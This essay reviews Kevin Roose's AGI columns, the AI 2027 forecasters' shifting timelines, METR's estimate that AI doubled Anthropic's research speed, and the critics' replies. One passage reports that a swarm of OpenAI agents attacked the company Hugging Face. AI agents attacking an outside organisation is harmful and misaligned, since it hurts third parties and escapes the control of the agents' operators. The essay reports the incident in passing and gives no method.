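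AI 2027 now opens with a note that 2027 was the authors' modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They added this clarification on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the column. Roose's readers couldn't have worked this out from his column, and even someone who opened the scenario could easily have missed it. Kokotajlo was partly responsible, since he gave Roose a flat prediction earlier than his own median. But Roose could have asked each forecaster for the date at which he gave even odds, and the answers would have shown that the two men disagreed by about three years.

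### Later dates, then earlier ones

Both men moved their dates back over the following months. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, lists their medians for AGI:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
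| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Press reports that winter gave 2034 as the project's new date for superintelligence. Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland listed 2034 among his medians, which are for AGI, an earlier milestone. The project complained that The Guardian and other papers had compared the mode of its old forecast with a different kind of number from its new model. It also said they had attributed the result to Kokotajlo when the website was showing Lifland's settings. The 2034 date probably came from that display.

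The display showed the model's prediction with every input set to its median, which can differ from the median prediction. For example, if a journey involves ten trains and each has a one in ten chance of being an hour late, the median delay for each train is zero. But there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will be late, so the median journey takes an hour longer than the timetable.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. At 65 percent of the predicted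 pace, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The most important prediction was far off, though the average didn't show it. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the project's own estimate, the speedup AI gave to AI research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. METR had found in a trial that programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A reply on the blog noted that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. That is good evidence that customers found AI useful, but the scenario depends on AI being useful to AI researchers.

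The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By July the project thought progress was at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace. In August it shortened its timelines slightly again, but Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

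The forecast changed sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier.

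### METR's estimate and the bottleneck question

METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

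The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

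Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which they put five months ahead of AI 2027. In the scenario, AI speeds up work on algorithms by 1.9 times at the end of 2026, or about 1.45 times for progress overall. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, and they were still unsure why it had been so wrong. The forecasters were right to change their minds, but a model that has just failed is a weak basis for confidence in the new dates.

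METR's finding counts against Roose's worry about bottlenecks, at least so far. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the scenario requires much more than a doubling. Doubling the speed of research means cutting the time it takes by half. A tenfold speed-up means cutting it by 90 percent, and Agent-4's fiftyfold speed-up means cutting it by 98 percent. Some slow step that hardly matters now, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish, could take up nearly all of the remaining time. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its report does little to settle Roose's other doubt, about skills that are hard to score.

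Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection in a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about how far AI could progress with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50 percent likely that AI would keep finding ways to use these more efficiently, until it had made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. He thought the evidence was too weak to show that this feedback loop would run that far before stalling.

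Erdil's caution seems justified, because METR's report is evidence that the loop has started, but the loop could still run into diminishing returns. His own dates have moved earlier too, though. In April 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's expectations for 2027 differ enough to be tested. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

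## What critics said of Roose's coverage, and the replies

Farhadi and Erdil disputed the forecasts themselves. Roose's critics in the press more often questioned whether a journalist should relay such forecasts, and how to word them. Few were responding to the March or April column. Some wrote before those columns appeared, and some were attacking his co-host, Casey Newton.

### Whether the word "AGI" helps readers

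On 9 April 2025, Max Read gave the fullest reply to the March column. He objected that nobody can measure AGI, and told CJR that the term also misleads readers. He said they imagine Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch, while AI is already changing business and politics bit by bit. Read conceded that people in the industry talk about AGI, but he wanted journalists to keep some distance from the industry's vocabulary. He said they could drop the term and still write that AI was powerful.

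Read had gone further in his newsletter in early March, before Roose's column came out. He pointed out that "A.G.I. is coming soon" could mean that a superintelligence is about to wake up, that computers will do office jobs, or just that AI companies will stop losing money. He also thought the term turned a long process into "a kind of eschatological product announcement", a day of judgment that people can only prepare for.

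Roose had partly answered this criticism in advance by predicting that people would argue over the definition of AGI and that the argument mostly wouldn't matter. That is a fair reply to the complaint that AGI is hard to measure, but a poor one to the complaint that the term is confusing. If the definition hardly matters, Roose could have dropped the term and told readers which tasks he expected AI to do, and by when.

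The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went much as Read would have expected, with a product announcement followed by more disagreement. The more useful news that autumn was the share of freelance projects that AI could complete and METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Neither depends on a definition of AGI. AI 2027 also did better than Roose's column on this point, because it defined separate milestones, such as a superhuman coder.

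Read was right about the term "AGI", but in the same newsletter he wrote that evidence was gathering that progress in AI's capabilities was slowing, and the Remote Labor Index has since shown the opposite. Roose may have come to see some of the trouble with the term. On his website, he now describes the March column as a case for taking seriously "the possibility of transformative AI", without mentioning AGI or a date, though he still put AGI in the title of his book.

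### What insiders know and what they gain

Read's other main complaint was about Roose's and Klein's sources. People inside AI companies had been saying such things for years, he wrote, and even the smartest of them "don't have much credibility when it comes to timelines". He told CJR that journalists who treat AGI as real also help the companies raise money. This particularly helped Altman, because OpenAI could leave its partnership with Microsoft once its board declared that it had achieved AGI.

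Later in 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry's power, argued more broadly that the promise of AGI sustains investment and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. It cited Roose's column only in a footnote, for the idea that big advances were "just around the corner". AI Now compared the enthusiasm for AGI to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. AI Now also thought that people who warn of extinction help the industry by making flawed systems sound all-powerful.

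Roose had responded to the charge of self-interest by naming experts with less to gain, including Hinton. That doesn't answer AI Now's argument, because a sincere warning can help a company raise money just as well as an insincere one. But we can learn little about whether a belief is true from whether it is profitable. To judge its truth, we need to know how good these people are at predicting AI.

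In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose* (2025), Gary Marcus recalled Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Nine years later, Marcus wrote, AI had not replaced a single radiologist that he knew of, and many parts of the world had a shortage. Less than two weeks after Marcus's essay, Roose cited Hinton as one of his independent experts.

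A survey also supported AI Now's position. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had asked nearly 500 AI researchers about AGI, and published the results in the same month as Roose's column. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Few of Roose's readers would have guessed that the doubters might be a large majority. However, the question was only about scaling current approaches, and a researcher could doubt that method and still expect somebody to find a better one within a few years.

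The insiders look more credible now than they did in early 2025, at least about the direction of progress. METR's report on Anthropic supports them, so Roose no longer has to rely so much on their word. A string of employees also left the AI labs warning of catastrophe after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Newton and Roose (2026) recount in *Introducing Machine Gods*. Their willingness to give up their jobs suggests they were sincere. None of this proves the insiders' dates right, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" could still arrive on time or years late.

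AI Now's claim that frightening talk helps the industry has held up less well. The public has turned against AI, so the warnings didn't work as advertising to voters, though they may have worked on investors.

### The lunch app

Marcus's essay of 2 March was about an earlier column, in which Roose described building small apps with AI. Roose, who had never written code, told an AI system what he wanted, and it wrote LunchBox Buddy, which suggests lunches from a photograph of the user's fridge.

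Marcus found free code for a nearly identical app on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and suspected that the AI had trained on it or on something like it. If so, the app showed that AI could reproduce a familiar program, but not that it could write a new one. Marcus also thought Roose had underestimated how hard it is to finish a system. Getting one 80 percent right is often easy, but the other 20 percent can take decades, as it has with driverless cars. Roose had admitted that the tools made mistakes, but he hadn't seriously considered how someone who couldn't read code would fix them. Marcus thought almost any expert could have told Roose that his examples were too easy.

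He predicted that errors in AI-written code would "likely persist for decades", especially in novel systems. Taken literally, this is almost certain to come true, because human programmers have also been making errors for decades. But his reasons can be tested, and evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts them.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was moved to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude as it converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. A program that large is not much use if it is only 80 percent right, so AI must have become much better at getting the last 20 percent right.

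Both jobs were poor tests of novelty, though, because they were rewrites and the engineers could check the new program against the old one. Mathematics offers a better test. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles. Nobody had proved it before, so the AI couldn't have copied the answer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

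Marcus was right that Roose's lunch app was weak evidence, but he was wrong about where the technology was heading, and Roose's conclusion on that was better.

Some of Marcus's other claims have not been disproved. He wrote that for another decade or two, big projects would need software architects who knew what they were doing, and experienced engineers were in charge of both rewrites. He also feared that enthusiastic columns would discourage children from learning to code. Twelve days later, Roose did advise schools to give technical skills a lower priority. It is too early to say who was right, because a child who was ten in 2025 won't be looking for a first job until the mid-2030s.

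The complaint that Roose doesn't consult sceptical experts is more justified for his coding column than for his AI 2027 column, where he quoted Farhadi dismissing the forecast. But Farhadi got only a few lines in a long article about Kokotajlo and Lifland.

### Newton's quarrel with the sceptics

Newton began the argument about sceptics in December 2024, when he published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer after attending an AI conference in Berkeley. He divided people into those who say that AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. He thought the first group, of which Marcus was his main example, kept focusing on what AI couldn't do while its developers steadily improved it.

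Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Newton had associated him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive and that language models would boom and crash like NFTs, a type of digital collectible. Before Newton's essay came out, Marcus had told him by email that AGI would come but would need new ideas. Marcus also rejected the choice between calling AI "fake" and calling it "dangerous", arguing that it can be both overrated and harmful because a model that gets facts wrong is a good tool for propaganda.

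Other writers made similar complaints. Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of AI sceptic, while Newton had divided them into two camps, according to Willison (2024) in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, thought AGI was little more than a science-fiction dream, so he disagreed with both Marcus and Newton. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, Marx recalled that Newton had come to regret keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency. His essay was about Newton and technology journalism in general and was not an attack on Roose.

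In his reply, Marcus conceded that if there was "even a 5% chance" that he was wrong about language models running out of steam, people should start preparing for AGI immediately. He wanted a global treaty, and pointed out that treaties tend to take a decade. This is very close to the third argument of Roose's March column, and Marcus made it three months earlier. Roose wrote that hardened sceptics were giving people a false sense of security, but that doesn't accurately describe Marcus, the best-known sceptic in the field.

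Newton admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but blamed him for supplying arguments to people who do. This is a bad way to judge a writer, because by the same standard Roose would be to blame for every investor who lost money after reading that AGI was near. AI Now holds roughly that view of Roose.

### Roose's own part in it

Roose complained in early March 2025 that he suffered a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously". Read partly sympathised, accepting that strangers probably told Roose that AI was a scam every time he posted about it, which would make scepticism seem stronger than it was. But he told CJR that the leading technology columnists at the biggest newspapers were "unquestionably non-skeptics". This seems right, since Joshua Rothman had recently taken a similar line to Roose's in The New Yorker, while the critics were writing mostly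 in newsletters.

Later in 2025, Roose posted on Bluesky that "You can't be a serious critic" of AI "if you're in denial about how useful it is". In Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, Albert Burneko granted that the sentence was true, but thought Roose was using it to imply much bigger claims, such as that AI is the future and that sensible people should adopt it. He also thought Roose wanted readers to confuse informed critics with the few people who say that AI has no uses.

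Roose's sentence can be read that way, and he didn't name the critics he had in mind. Newton's essay has the same fault. The view that AI is useless is easy to refute, but hardly any of the critics in this dispute held it. Read used AI to transcribe audio, and Marcus wrote that programmers used it a lot.

Burneko's theory of Roose's motives was that some people sincerely believe life is about picking winners, and that Roose had bet on the rich men behind cryptocurrency, NFTs and now AI. Nothing Roose could write would count against this theory, because praise for AI would be taken as backing the winners and warnings about it as telling people how powerful the winners are. The theory also has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. Burneko's stronger point was that Roose had been enthusiastic about cryptocurrency in the Times. Read similarly asked for an article by a believer in AI explaining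 why cryptocurrency had failed and AI wouldn't. A good answer in 2025 would have been that people were already using AI for ordinary work, as Read had noticed.

Several critics, including Marcus, have accused Roose of doing the AI companies' marketing. Some of his work seems to contradict this. He reported the concerns of OpenAI's whistleblowers in 2024, and he described AI systems to CBS News as "charming sociopaths." Marcus had a better case when he complained that Roose and Newton let Amodei speak almost unchallenged in an interview on Hard Fork. He added that Newton's boyfriend had recently started work at Anthropic. Newton said there was no conflict of interest, and the relationship raised a question about Newton's independence, not Roose's.

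A second article, Defector's *Only Kevin Roose's Editors Despise Him More Than I Do*, attacked Roose for calling AI systems "intelligent" in a report on whether they might be conscious. The writer mocked him as a man who was once convinced that a chatbot wanted him to leave his wife. That is unfair to his Bing column, where he explained that the model was guessing at likely words.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed AI 2027, the subject of Roose's April column, in *AGI* (2025), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They called the forecast science fiction and said they wanted to ridicule its authors, not debate them. They noticed that Kokotajlo's biography on the AI 2027 site listed a New York Times article about him, written by Roose, among his credentials. This is a real problem with profiles of forecasters, because a reporter writes about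 someone who seems important and the article then becomes evidence of his importance.

The critics' objections to the forecast were weaker. Hanna doubted that anyone would build the computing power described in the scenario, because Microsoft and others already seemed to be scaling back their data centres. But Microsoft planned to invest about $170 billion of capital in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026).

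### "AI realism"

When Roose and Newton launched Machine Gods in October 2026, they called their approach "AI realism". They place themselves between sceptics such as Marcus and Bender, who think language models have flaws that will keep them from anything like superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to advance the technology as fast as possible. They group themselves with the "hundreds of millions of normal people" who want to know what the news means for them.

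This is kinder to Marcus than Newton's essay was, and closer to what Marcus believes. But the sceptics are making a claim about what AI can do, while the accelerationists are making a demand about what governments should do, so somebody could agree with both. On what AI can do, Roose has been near the confident end since at least March 2025. He may well be right, but calling his position realism makes it sound like a compromise.

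They also suggest that each side's views reflect its interests. Investors dislike rules that would cost them money, and academics who have spent their careers on other approaches to AI may not want language models to succeed. The point about interests is a fair answer to Read and AI Now, who wrote as though only believers had something to gain. It also applies to journalists, since Roose and Newton have a book and a podcast that will do better if AI becomes the biggest story of the century.

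Other parts of the statement answer the criticism more directly. AI Now had complained that talk of AGI makes the future seem inevitable, but Roose and Newton write that "nothing is inevitable" and that people's choices over the next few years will decide what happens. They promise to say when they don't know what to think. They want to take warnings of catastrophe seriously without leaving their audience hopeless, and to ask what could go right as well as what could go wrong. In an email announcing the show, they promised to report what AI companies do, not just what they say, according to Newsroom America's *NPR launching new AI podcast 'Machine Gods'* (2026).

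That last promise will be the hardest to keep, because Roose still gets much of his material from insiders. *The AGI Chronicles* draws on more than 150 interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He keeps more distance from them than he once did, though, and NPR presented its interview about the book as being on the "quasi-religious pursuit" of AGI. For the second episode of Machine Gods, he and Newton invited two safety researchers who were also insiders but had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had recently fired them.
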